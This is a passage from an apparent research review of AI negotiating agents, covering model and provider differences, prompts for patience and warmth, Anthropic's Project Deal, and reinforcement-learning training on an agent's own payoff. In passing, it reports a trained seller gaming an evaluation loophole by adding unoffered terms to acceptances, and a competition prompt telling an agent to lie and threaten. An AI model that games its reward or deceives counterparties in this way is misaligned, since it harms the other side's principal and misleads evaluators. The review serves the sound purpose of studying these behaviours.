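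Qwen's success at claiming surplus differs between buying and selling, which a single score would hide. A company might therefore choose one model to buy for it and another to sell. The researchers conclude that a model's provider is a more reliable predictor of who gains than its capability is. However, these pairings included only one flagship model per provider, so the pattern could equally be due to the individual models. In mirror-play, the buyer's share ranged from 53% to 91% across Alibaba's three models, which also suggests caution about assuming that a provider's models all bargain alike.

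Language explains only part of these differences. When the agents could exchange only numerical offers, the providers ranked in the same order, but average efficiency fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. Some models' results changed, with GPT-5-mini's share of the surplus as a buyer rising from 41.9% to 51.3%.

### Patience as an instruction

A patient party can afford to refuse a poor offer. In Ariel Rubinstein's theory of alternating offers under full information, a party proposing a deal must leave the other side what it could get by refusing and proposing next. Let b and s be the buyer's and seller's discount factors, x the buyer's share when it proposes first, and y the seller's share when it proposes first. Then x = 1 − s × y and y = 1 − b × x, which gives

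x = (1 − s) ÷ (1 − b × s)

With b at 0.9 and s at 0.4, a buyer that proposes first gets 94%. If the factors are reversed, it gets 16%.

The language models followed this pattern less strongly. Their buyers got 70.9% of the surplus when the buyer was the patient side and 40.2% when the seller was, compared with about 91% and 13% in the benchmark. Efficiency hardly changed, so patience mostly affected how the surplus was divided.

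Liang and Xu attribute to patience 90% of the variation in buyers' shares that their design explains, but this does not show that patience matters more than the choice of model. The design explains only 15% of the total variation, and the calculation includes the model's tier but not its provider. The buyer's average share differs by 31 percentage points between the two extreme patience settings and by 53 points between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max in mirror-play.

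A principal can write any discount factor into its agent's prompt, even one that misstates how much the principal loses from delay. Liang and Xu tested whether misstating the factor helps the principal. When the true factor was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers if the prompt stated it truthfully. As buyers, five of the nine earned more when the prompt gave a lower factor. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine earned more as sellers if the prompt gave it as 0.9.

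At a true factor of 0.9, choosing the best of three settings for each model and situation would have raised buyers' payoffs by about 75 on average and sellers' by 18. The buyers' gain is about 5% of the average joint surplus available. These estimates are probably too high, because the same noisy averages of 15 negotiations were used both to choose the best setting and to measure its gain. The other agent was also told the factor and had no reason to doubt it. In a real negotiation, the other side would have to infer an agent's patience from its behaviour.

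### Stronger and weaker agents in a real market

Anthropic's Project Deal tested how differences in model strength affect bargaining over real goods that people kept. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting them. Four versions of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone, while in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

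Employees exchanged goods based on only one market, in which every agent was Opus and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The comparison between models comes mainly from the mixed markets. Models were assigned at random there, which makes the comparison more credible than one between people who chose their own agents.

The same person completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku (2.07, p = 0.001). The number of deals roughly indicates how much value was created, since a sale normally moves an item to someone who values it more, but nobody measured how much the items were worth to either party. Extra deals for one agent may also displace someone else's, because each item can be sold only once and budgets are limited. An individual item was 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell with an Opus seller, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p =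 0.057).

The evidence on prices is clearer. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so each effect is roughly 12–13% of that. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was. For a given sale, such a price difference changes only how the surplus is divided. Anthropic cautions that the estimates could overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades. It also notes that Zhu, Sun, Nian and others reached similar conclusions in 2025 about model size and negotiating ability.

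People who had weaker agents did not reliably notice. Of 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The 95% interval for the proportion preferring Opus runs from roughly 40% to 80%, so the result is compatible with chance but also with a real preference for Opus. Fairness ratings were almost identical, at 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals on a scale where 4 is balanced.

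Some participants asked their agents to bargain aggressively. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After accounting for the higher asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressive instructions on sellers' prices, and none on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid.

The null result for bargaining style is weaker evidence than the comparison between models, because participants chose their own style. The estimate is also imprecise. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more, with a 95% interval of roughly −$3.30 to $4.50, so aggressive bargaining could still have saved buyers as much as the $2.45 saved by having Opus as the buyer.

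### What changes when a stronger agent takes over

The most direct test of whether strength enlarges the surplus or shifts it from one agent to the other is to replace one agent and keep its opponent fixed. In the supply contract, with GPT-5-mini as the seller, a GPT-5-mini buyer got 41.9% of the surplus and a GPT-5.2 buyer got 52.3%. Liang and Xu found no significant difference in efficiency between mixed pairs (96.8%) and pairs of identical models (96.1%), so almost all of the stronger buyer's gain came from the seller.

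The same test can be applied to flagships from different providers, although both have similar claims to being strong. Against a Qwen3-Max seller, GPT-5.2 got 66.4% of the surplus with 91.9% efficiency, and Gemini 3 Pro got 79.0% with 94.0% efficiency. Multiplying the two figures gives the approximate proportion of the best possible surplus that each side received:

| Buyer | Buyer's surplus | Qwen seller's surplus | Joint surplus |
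|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61.0% | 30.9% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3% | 19.7% | 94.0% |

Gemini increased both the joint surplus and its own share. Of its gain of about 13 percentage points, roughly 2 came from new surplus and 11 came from Qwen's share.

Model strength increases the total surplus much more when the weaker model misses obvious gains or signs contracts that lose money. Two copies of GPT-5.2 reached 98.2% of the possible surplus, nearly 14 percentage points more than two copies of GPT-4o-mini. Recent models leave little surplus unclaimed in this simple contract, so differences in strength mainly affect how it is divided. In PieArena's consulting job, some capable models lost a fifth or more of the surplus, so there is more room for value creation.

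In Zhu and colleagues' study, GPT-5 ranks first both in efficiency when bargaining with its own copy (mirror play) and in the share it takes against other models, so it is the best candidate for enlarging the surplus while also taking more of it. It took 55.7% of the surplus in the two multi-issue cross-play scenarios, leaving 44.3% for the other side. The other side would do as well as under an even split only if the joint surplus were about 13% larger. The models' efficiency in mirror play averaged 85.8%, so an increase of that size would require about 97% efficiency, slightly more than GPT-5 achieved with itself.

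## What instructions to be warm or tough change

A principal that cannot get a stronger model can still rewrite its agent's instructions. In the largest test of this, researchers at MIT invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents and ran every agent on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals, which raised both sides' average results, but they took a slightly smaller share of most deals.

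### The MIT competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues, describes the competition. Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, and then 254 of them submitted prompts for a preliminary round over the price of a used table. After seeing their agents' results, they could revise their prompts for the final round, which received 197 entries. That round had one negotiation over price alone, for a used chair, and two over multiple issues, for an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent negotiated with every other agent in both roles.

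The first version of the study reports about 120,000 negotiations, which roughly matches the 115,836 in the final round. The later total of 180,098 also includes 64,262 from the preliminary round. These were all about the price of the table, so they add no evidence about multi-issue bargaining.

In the chair sale, a store would sell the buyer a similar chair for $120 or pay the seller $40 for this one, so any deal created a joint surplus of $80. In the two contract negotiations, one side could earn at most 3,500 points, and an impasse gave each side 500. The researchers told every agent that it could walk away. They also told it to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behaviour on the entrant's advice.

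The judges scored agents on value claimed, value created, the number of messages they needed and the impression they left on the other side. Entrants therefore had a reason to make their agents likeable even when this did not get them a better deal. Other agents rated these impressions. To check such ratings, the researchers had a model read transcripts of negotiations involving people and answer the Subjective Value Inventory as each person might have. Its ratings correlated moderately (0.58) with the people's own.

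### How the researchers scored warmth and dominance

GPT-4.5 rated each prompt's emphasis on warmth and on dominance from 0 to 100. Warmth meant friendliness, empathy and an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant assertiveness, firmness and advocacy for one's own interests. The scoring instructions stressed that a prompt could be high on both. One of the researchers also rated a random fifth of the prompts, and the two sets of scores agreed well, with intraclass correlations of 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

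The researchers then estimated an equation for each outcome:

outcome = constant + a × warmth + b × dominance + error

The coefficient a is the average difference in the outcome for each extra point of warmth among prompts with the same dominance. When the outcome is whether the agents reached a deal, a logistic regression relates the warmth and dominance scores to the odds of a deal. Standard errors are clustered by agent and by pair.

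### More deals, with a smaller share of each

Another set of regressions includes the opponent's scores as well as the agent's own, to show who gained. The table multiplies the estimates by 50, so they show the difference associated with 50 extra points of warmth or dominance. The columns headed "all" include impasses, counted as 500 points for each side.

| 50 extra points of | Contract | Own points, all | Other side's points, all | Own points, deals only | Other side's points, deals only |
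|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Employment | +112 | +149 | −33 | +41 |
| Warmth | Rental | +228 | +325 | −88 | +84 |
| Dominance | Employment | +26† | −22† | +28 | −35 |
| Dominance | Rental | −17† | −51† | +10† | −23 |

† Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Across all negotiations, whether or not they ended in a deal, a warmer agent earned more and its opponent gained even more. In completed deals, the warmer agent earned less and its opponent gained almost exactly that amount, so warmth had no significant effect on their combined payoff. Overall, warmth was associated with a higher joint surplus and a higher payoff for the agent's own principal, but a smaller share of that surplus.

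The gain came from avoiding impasses. On average, the agents reached a deal in 69% of the employment negotiations and 63% of the rental ones. Based on the estimates and these averages, an agent 50 points warmer than average would reach a deal in about 77% of employment negotiations and 75% of rental ones.

The break-even rule shows why the smaller share was worth accepting. In the rental negotiations, the warmer agent's share of the surplus in each deal would be about 48.1%, compared with 50% for an average agent. Giving up the extra warmth to get back to 50% would be worthwhile only if the agent lost less than about 4% of deals as a result, but it would lose about 16%. In the employment negotiations, the break-even loss is about 2% and the actual loss about 10%.

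MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release for the study's publication in PNAS, says that warm agents consistently outperformed cold and ruthless ones. This is true of averages that include impasses. But among completed deals, warmer agents did worse in both contracts and in the table sale, and no better in the chair sale.

Dominance had less consistent effects. Among completed deals, agents with 50 more points of dominance got about $4 more in the chair sale and 28 more points in the employment contract, but no clear gain in the rental contract or the table sale. Dominance also reduced the joint total in both contracts, by 7 to 17 points out of several thousand.

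The chair sale most clearly shows the two ways an agent can get a higher payoff. Counting impasses, 50 extra points of either warmth or dominance was associated with about $3 more for the agent. The other side also gained about $4.50 when the agent was warmer, because more sales went through, but lost about $2.50 when the agent was more dominant, because it got a worse price.

Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports that aggressive agents were more likely to end in impasse. Agents that people would call aggressive tend to be both dominant and cold, and the regressions link impasses more consistently to coldness than to dominance. Dominance had no significant effect on the deal rate in any of the three final-round negotiations. In the preliminary table sale, deals were rarer when the opposing agent was more dominant, but the agent's own dominance made no significant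 difference.

### What "value created" measured

The competition provides little evidence about whether warm agents find better packages, because the combined value of completed deals hardly varied. The two sides' points added up to about 4,290 in a typical employment deal, with a standard deviation of only 87 around the regression's prediction. For rental deals, the total was about 5,470 and the standard deviation was 264.

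Agents differed in the value they created mostly because they differed in how often they reached a deal. In the employment negotiations, agents' deal rates ranged from 44% to 84%. If every deal were worth 4,290 points and every impasse 1,000, these rates alone would produce averages from about 2,450 to 3,760 points. The actual averages ranged from 2,457 to 3,772. Vaccaro and colleagues instead take this wide range as a sign of how much integrative negotiation skill matters.

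Warm agents asked more questions and expressed more gratitude. In human negotiations, asking about priorities is one way to find a better package, but here the joint total per deal did not rise. The narrow spread in joint totals could mean that the agents had already found most of the available gains, or that they all missed the same ones.

### Three agents

An entry named "The Art of the Deal" scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Its prompt told it to lie, attack, make threats and never settle. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value because so many of its negotiations ended without a deal.

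In one chair negotiation, the tough seller asked for $150 and rejected an offer of $125. The store would have paid the seller $40 for the chair, and the buyer could have bought one elsewhere for $120, so the joint surplus was $80. The rejected offer would have given the seller $85, more than the whole surplus. The seller then held out for $140 until the buyer left. Despite its tough manner, it also revealed its reservation value by telling the buyer twice that the store would pay only $40.

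The agent "Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its prompt made rapport the overriding goal and told it to ask questions, acknowledge feelings and agree with criticism. The prompt also told it to open with an extreme offer, never reveal its reservation price and use everything it learned to get a better deal. MIT Sloan reports that the agent did well at reaching deals, claiming value, creating value and leaving a good impression.

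A friendly selling agent opened at $150 and sold a chair for $126 with a cushion included. Leaving aside the cushion's value, the seller gained $86 and the buyer ended up $6 worse off than if they had gone to the store. An agent can therefore be friendly and still make a deal that the other agent's principal should have refused.

The regressions suggest that an agent with 50 extra points of both warmth and dominance would earn about the same number of points per deal in the employment contract (−33 from warmth, +28 from dominance), but 78 fewer in the rental contract (−88 and +10). Vaccaro and colleagues also tested whether the two traits reinforce each other, as one would expect from dual concern theory, and found no sign that they do. "Therapist 2.0" may have benefited from each trait separately, or from other parts of its long prompt.

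The overall winner, "NegoMate", relied on preparation. Before bargaining, it had to write out its role, rank its objectives, assess the other side and set its walk-away point. It then summarised its strategy, including an opening position, a plan for concessions and a target. Its instructions were to keep this analysis from the other side. NegoMate came first for points earned in the multi-issue negotiations, second for the impression it left and third for value created. Since value created mostly tracked the deal rate, NegoMate probably reached deals unusually often while also getting good terms.

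Its success suggests that a prompt can help an agent in ways other than making it warmer or more dominant. Another entrant claimed a great deal of value by exploiting a weakness peculiar to language models.

### Whether warmth caused the results

Every agent in the round robin faced all the others, so easier opponents cannot explain the results. But entrants chose their own instructions, and people who wrote warm prompts may also have written prompts that were better in other ways. A careful author who covers preparation, concessions and walk-away points may well add a paragraph on rapport. The regressions do not adjust for prompt length, whether the prompt called for planning, or its author's experience.

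A low warmth score can reflect a poor prompt rather than a cold one. The entire prompt for an entry named "Loser" was "Be the worst negotiator possible". It scored 0 for both warmth and dominance, so it counts as a cold agent in the regressions, although adding a few kind words would be unlikely to improve its performance. One entry among 197 cannot produce the overall result, but any short or careless prompt is likely to score low on warmth because it contains few instructions of any kind.

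The definition of dominance also includes advice on setting a first offer, using one's outside option and answering counteroffers, which are basic negotiating skills. Some of the apparent benefit of toughness may therefore come from knowing how to negotiate.

A better test would take the same prompts and add or remove only the warm sentences. The entrants' own revisions can't isolate the effect of warmth, because entrants could change everything in their prompts at once. Among the 157 people who entered both rounds, prompts became less warm and more dominant on average after the preliminary results, even though warmer agents had earned more in the preliminary round.

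Warmth and dominance together explain 1% or less of the variation between individual contract negotiations, because many other things affect a single result. But warmth matters in averages over hundreds of negotiations, where 50 extra points of warmth are associated with a gain slightly larger than one standard deviation of the agents' average scores.

The age of the model is a more serious limitation. GPT-4o-mini often bargains badly whatever its manner. In one chair negotiation, a warm seller asked for $100, the buyer suggested a price closer to $120, and the seller then cut its price to $90. In TERMS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini closed only about half of the feasible negotiations, while several newer models closed nearly all.

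Warmth helped agents by preventing impasses, so it helps less when impasses are rare. If an agent already closes 97% of its negotiations, warmth can raise its number of deals by at most about 3%. By the rental estimates, a warm agent needs about 4% more deals to make up for its smaller share, so it would lose money. By the employment estimates, it needs only 2% more, so it could still gain a little. Warmth would remain more valuable where impasses are common, as they were for some pairings of newer models in PieArena.

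Outside options matter for the same reason. In the competition, a typical deal was worth four to five times as much to each side as an impasse, so agents had a lot to gain by keeping the other side talking. If both sides had better alternatives, they would gain less from avoiding an impasse. Curhan also says in Walsh's article that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side treats it coldly, in which case warmth would have little effect.

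There is little evidence from newer models. In Project Deal, aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices, but participants chose the style there too.

### Personas assigned by researchers

Researchers can rule out differences in prompt-writing skill by writing all the personas themselves and keeping everything else the same. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. They told some agents to act desperate and others to be cunning and sly. The agents played three games: splitting $100, exchanging two kinds of resources and haggling over a price.

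Agents that pretended to be desperate raised their payoffs by 20% against a standard GPT-4. A desperate buyer pleaded that its funds were limited and promised to be forever grateful for a lower price. In theory, a party that admits it badly needs a deal weakens its position. The plea may have worked because GPT-4 responded with sympathy. That would fit the later TERMS-Bench finding that models earn less when the other side's messages contain emotional cues.

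Insults could also work. In one game, an agent with the cunning persona mocked an offer of $50 out of $100 and got $60. Bianchi and colleagues report that aggressive behaviour can substantially increase an agent's win rate. But their win rate excludes ties, which include games without an exchange, so it doesn't reflect any deals lost through aggression. The payoff figure for desperate agents is therefore more informative.

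In these games, closing a deal is the only way to create value. Within a deal, the two sides only split the $100, settle the price or divide the stock of resources, so whatever a persona gains comes from the other side. The results do show that wording alone can change how value is divided, at least with models from 2023. Prompting for patience had a similar effect in Liang and Xu's supply contract, where it changed who got the surplus much more than the size of the surplus.

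*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* compares cooperative, selfish and fair personas in a prisoner's dilemma between people and GPT-4 agents, with 144 agents in each group. The agents differed only in their role-play instructions. The cooperative persona tried to maximise the joint outcome, the selfish one maximised its own payoff, and the fair one disliked unequal outcomes but could still put its own interests first. Only the fair agents overcame the "machine penalty", people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people.

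This fits the idea that concern for the other side works better when an agent also looks after itself. But it is indirect evidence about bargaining, because the players chose whether to cooperate and did not negotiate a price or contract terms. People may also punish selfishness or exploit generosity in ways that another AI agent would not.

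## What training on an agent's own payoff changes

Training an agent on its principal's payoff usually makes it earn more in the kind of bargain it was trained on. Where researchers report both sides' results, much of the gain comes out of the other side's payoff, but some trained agents also increased the joint surplus.

### The training loop

Well before the current AI assistants existed, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained models to negotiate in text over a set of books, hats and balls, a task researchers still use. Each player has private values for the items, scaled so that the whole set is worth 10 points to each. If one player cares more about the hats and the other more about the books, both can gain by trading hats for books, so each benefits from finding out what the other wants.

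Training on an agent's own payoff repeats a cycle in which the model plays a full negotiation, a program scores how good the result is for the model's principal, and the training software updates the model's weights. The score comes only at the end of the negotiation, so the model gets no direct guidance about which messages contributed to it.

Tabacof and Joglekar trained their four Gemma 4 sellers, which range from 2.3 billion to 31 billion parameters, against two OpenAI models playing the buyer. In each training step, a seller negotiated 16 scenarios eight times each, and the software compared each result with the other seven from the same scenario. If one negotiation earned 0.60 and the other seven averaged 0.50, the update made the messages in that negotiation more likely. This comparison kept the seller from being rewarded just for drawing an easy scenario. A separate penalty limited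 how far the model moved from its original behaviour.

The reward for each negotiation was

reward = outcome − 0.05 × (malformed turns ÷ seller's turns) − 0.05 × (rounds beyond the ninth ÷ 3)

The outcome is the seller's utility on the 0-to-1 scale described earlier, or −0.3 after an impasse. Negotiations last at most 12 rounds. A deal worth 0.60 to the seller, reached in round 11 with no malformed messages, therefore earns 0.60 − 0.05 × 2/3 ≈ 0.567. The buyer's payoff matters to the seller only because the buyer may refuse a contract that is bad for the buyer.

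### Where the sellers' extra payoff came from

Tabacof and Joglekar tested each trained seller and its untrained base on the same 1,152 negotiations. These covered 64 scenarios in each of nine commercial settings, played against two buyers not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The two sides had directly opposed interests on some contract terms, such as price. On the rest, each side had its own preferred option.

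The researchers varied the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. At the lower rate, after 104 steps, training raised the average score by 0.001 for the 2.3B model, 0.023 for the 4.5B model, 0.063 for the 12B model and 0.078 for the 31B model. At triple that rate, after only 56 steps, the gains were 0.037 for the 2.3B model and 0.089 for the 4.5B model. The results at the lower rate understated how much the two smaller models could learn. These models also have a different architecture from the two larger ones, so the differences in gains cannot be attributed to size alone.

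The table shows how the two sides' utilities changed in scenarios where both the trained seller and its base reached a deal. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Model | Learning rate | Seller, opposed terms | Seller, other terms | Seller, total | Buyer | Both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | lower | +0.010 | +0.015 | +0.025 | −0.013 | +0.011 |
| 4.5B | lower | +0.006 | +0.018 | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
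| 12B | lower | +0.049 | +0.016 | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31B | lower | +0.062 | +0.016 | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 2.3B | triple | +0.015 | +0.019 | +0.034 | −0.011 | +0.023 |
| 4.5B | triple | +0.037 | +0.051 | +0.088 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
| 12B | triple | +0.062 | +0.015 | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31B | triple | +0.065 | +0.015 | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |
| 2.3B | ten times | +0.061 | +0.044 | +0.105 | −0.105 | 0.000 |

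At the lower rate, the 31B seller gained 0.078 and the buyer lost 0.072, so about 93% of the seller's gain came from the buyer. The joint total showed no detectable change (95% interval −0.013 to 0.025). At triple the rate, the seller gained 0.080 but the buyer lost only 0.039, and the joint total rose by 0.042 (interval 0.023 to 0.060). About half of this seller's gain came from the larger total. Both versions and the base model reached a deal in nearly every negotiation, so leaving out impasses does not distort the comparison.

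The two 31B sellers earned almost the same for their own principals, averaging 0.620 and 0.623, but one left buyers noticeably better off than the other did. A developer who looked only at the reward would consider them equally good. The reward depends only on the seller's payoff, so training on it does not favor the seller that creates more value.

The seller's share can be roughly estimated by dividing its utility by the sum of both utilities. For the 31B model, this share was 45% before training, 52% after training at the lower rate and 50% after training at triple that rate. Training at the triple rate raised both the joint total and the seller's share, but the buyer's utility fell from 0.655 to 0.616.

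Only the 4.5B seller at the lower rate made a clear gain without measurably reducing the buyer's utility. It gained 0.024 while the buyer's utility stayed the same (interval −0.009 to 0.010), and its share rose from about 38% to 39%. At triple the rate, the same model gained more than three times as much, but the buyer lost 0.055.

The joint totals add utilities on two different scales, so it is unclear whether they measure value creation. Suppose price accounts for 40% of the seller's utility and 20% of the buyer's. Moving the price a tenth of its range in the seller's favour adds 0.04 to the seller's utility and takes 0.02 from the buyer's. The total rises by 0.02 although the buyer gets nothing in return. At triple the rate, 0.065 of the 31B seller's 0.080 gain came from opposed terms such as price, so part of the increase in the total could have arisen this way. It could also reflect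 real trades, in which the seller gave way on one opposed term to gain on another. Tabacof and Joglekar did not calculate distances to the Pareto frontier, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

The researchers also trained each version only once, and the two 31B sellers trained for different numbers of steps, so the difference between them could be due to chance or step count rather than the learning rate. The breakdown of the gains is exploratory because the researchers chose it after seeing the main results. The buyers were frozen models that could not learn to resist a tougher seller. Because the seller had no outside option, it could not learn when to walk away.

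The gains may also depend on practice in a particular setting. In a used-car sale that was not used in training, the 31B sellers improved by only 0.008 and 0.006. With 128 negotiations per seller, the intervals include a gain of about 0.04 and a loss of 0.02 to 0.03.

Small errors in a test can also hide effects of this size. An early version of the evaluation software removed the seller's prose before the buyer could read it and shortened the talks. Correcting these and other faults changed some scores by up to about 0.4, several times the largest training gain. Tabacof and Joglekar discarded the earlier results and reran the evaluation.

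### Exploiting the training opponents

Rewarding an agent for its own payoff can reduce the joint total, as it did for the 2.3B seller trained at ten times the lower rate. In the negotiations where both this seller and its base reached a deal, the trained seller got 0.105 more than the base and the buyer got 0.105 less, so the joint total stayed the same. But the trained seller closed only 87.6% of its negotiations, compared with 93.9% for the base. If an impasse counts as zero for both sides, the average joint total per negotiation falls from about 1.09 to 1.03.

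The seller's own average score still rose by 0.050, because the better terms outweighed the extra impasses. But nearly all of this improvement came against GPT-5.6-Terra, which comes from the same developer as the training buyers. The seller gained 0.112 against that buyer and showed no clear change against Claude Sonnet 5 (−0.012, with an interval of −0.040 to 0.017). In negotiations that failed, the seller repeated the same refusal to concede for all twelve of its turns. GPT models apparently gave in to this repeated refusal more often than Claude did, but testing one buyer from each developer is not enough to establish that the developer is the cause.

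The seller had also learned to use a loophole. During training, a seller could close a deal by adding terms to its acceptance, even if the buyer had never offered them. The evaluation software ignored such additions. This seller added terms in 56% of the acceptances that closed its deals, compared with 5% or less for the untrained models. Its messages also deteriorated, and more than nine in ten contained a stray fragment of the code that agents use to record their offers.

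### Holding out and closing deals

In a negotiation over price alone, an agent's average payoff depends on how often it reaches a deal and how large a share of the surplus it gets from each one, so training on this payoff should lead it to weigh better terms against the risk of losing the deal.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, followed a buyer as it learned this balance. They trained a 30B Qwen3 model to buy products from a seller running on the same base model. Their software prevented the seller from agreeing to a price below its cost. The reward for a completed purchase, limited to between −1 and 1, was

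reward = (buyer's budget − price) ÷ |buyer's budget − seller's cost|

The reward is "verifiable" because a program can calculate it from the price and the two private limits, without a person or another model judging the negotiation. If the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, a price of $35 earns the buyer 0.75. If the budget is $30 and the cost is $40, any deal puts the buyer at least $10 over budget and earns it −1. An impasse earns 0, so this buyer, unlike Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers, has a reason to walk away from a bad deal. A malformed message or an offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1.

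Before training, the buyer opened close to its full budget. In the first 12 training iterations, it learned to open much lower, and its reward rose. Between iterations 12 and 20, it opened so low that many negotiations ended in deadlock, and the lost deals offset the better prices. Its reward then recovered up to iteration 60. Liu and colleagues attribute the recovery to better-timed concessions and more persuasive arguments. They report that the trained buyer extracted more surplus than untrained models over ten times its size, including against sellers stronger than the one it trained with.

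The buyer's aggression reduced the joint surplus during the deadlock phase. Deals later recovered, but once a deal was certain, any further improvement in the buyer's price came out of the seller's share. Training can therefore make an agent much better at claiming value, but its effect on the joint surplus depends on how often the agents reach a deal.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, a follow-up by the same lead researcher, trained a 30B model in a market with several buyers and concluded that this kind of training increases utility more effectively than using a larger model. Tabacof and Joglekar point out that the follow-up compared one trained size with larger untrained models. In their own experiments, none of the trained 2.3B sellers matched the untrained 12B model, but the best trained 12B seller scored 0.601, ahead of the untrained 31B model at 0.542.

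In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) found a sharper conflict between getting good terms and reaching deals. They first trained 8B and 14B Qwen3 models to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, then trained them further by having them bargain with GPT-4.1 for a reward based on the outcome. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in completed deals but usually lowered the deal rate. Training on this reward restored the deal rate but returned the share to about its original level.

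Multiplying the deal rate by each side's share gives the fraction of the available surplus that side received. The table lists the cases against GPT-4.1 where the effects are clearest.

| Agent and stage | Deal rate | Agent's share per deal | Agent's average | GPT-4.1's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer, untrained | 53.5% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 41.5% |
| 8B buyer, after imitation | 69.8% | 40.8% | 28.5% | 41.3% |
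| 14B seller, untrained | 97.3% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 59.0% |
| 14B seller, after both stages | 99.0% | 40.2% | 39.8% | 59.2% |

The 8B buyer was the exception to the fall in deal rates. Imitation made it tougher and more competent, so it closed more deals and took a larger share of each. GPT-4.1 received almost exactly as much as before, so the buyer's gain roughly equalled the value of the extra deals. Against o3-mini, which the trained agents had not practised against, the buyer's average rose from 6.4% to 25.1% and the seller's fell from 50.6% to 44.4%, so the joint surplus still rose.

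The 14B seller became too selective after imitation, closing only 49.3% of feasible negotiations. Trained sellers at this stage took 51% to 68% of the surplus per deal, depending on the model, the opponent and the item's price. Even at 68%, this seller would have averaged less than 34% of the surplus across all feasible negotiations, less than it earned before training. It therefore needed to become less selective, and payoff training moved it in that direction.

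Bergemann and colleagues blame the conflict on their reward:

reward = 0.5 × valid messages + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistency + share of the surplus

Each component of the reward runs from 0 to 1, and the last, for surplus, is zero after both an impasse and a deal that loses money. The paper argues that the second stage pushed the models towards closing because a deal might earn something and walking away never does. This explanation fits the 14B seller but not the 8B buyer. After the second stage, the buyer took only 20.4% per deal against GPT-4.1, so even closing every deal would have earned it less than the 28.5% it had averaged before. Training that maximised the surplus component would not have made that change. The other three components make up 1.5 of the maximum reward of 2.5, so the buyer may have given up surplus to score higher on tidier messages, or the training may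 have worked poorly.

The reward also failed to discourage losses. In scenarios where no deal could benefit both sides, the 8B seller accepted a loss in 4.0% of negotiations with o3-mini before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after payoff training. Bergemann and colleagues suggest adding an explicit penalty for such deals, which Liu and colleagues' reward includes.

An agent can get good terms and still close most of its deals. Bergemann and colleagues also ran a tournament among five models without bargaining training. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the others, and then conceded quickly. It took 77.0% of the surplus per deal and closed 95.6% of feasible negotiations, both the highest of the five. As a buyer, however, it sometimes persuaded sellers to accept losses. When no price could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 still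 sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of their negotiations.

### Rewards centred on a fair deal

In SocialRL, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft trained a 4B Qwen3 model separately for each of six tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the agent did for its own principal.

| Task | What the agents negotiate | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | books, hats and balls | 0.583 | 0.656 |
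| CaSiNo | food, water and firewood | 0.476 | 0.503 |
| Job Interview | salary and four other terms | 0.479 | 0.594 |
| Craigslist | price | 0.318 | 0.583 |
| Marketplace | price | 0.174 | 0.838 |
| Calendar | meeting time | 0.301 | 0.540 |

For the first three tasks, the researchers calculated a reference deal for each scenario that was both efficient and fair. In the two games about dividing items, the reference is the agent's best result among deals on the Pareto frontier in which neither side would prefer the other's items. In the job interview, it is the deal that gives the worse-off party as much as possible. The reward then follows an S-shaped curve centred on the agent's utility from that deal:

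reward = [s((u − m) ÷ 0.2) − s(−m ÷ 0.2)] ÷ [s((1 − m) ÷ 0.2) − s(−m ÷ 0.2)]

Here u is the agent's utility, m is its utility from the reference deal, and s(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). If m is 0.6, raising u from 0.6 to 0.7 adds about 0.15 to the reward, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.08. The agent therefore gains the most reward by improving deals near the reference.

The reference makes scenarios of different difficulty comparable, but it does not make the reward depend on fairness. The reward always rises with the agent's own utility. Two deals worth 0.7 to the agent get the same reward, even if the other side receives twice as much in one deal as in the other. The two deals would get different rewards if the reward counted both sides' payoffs.

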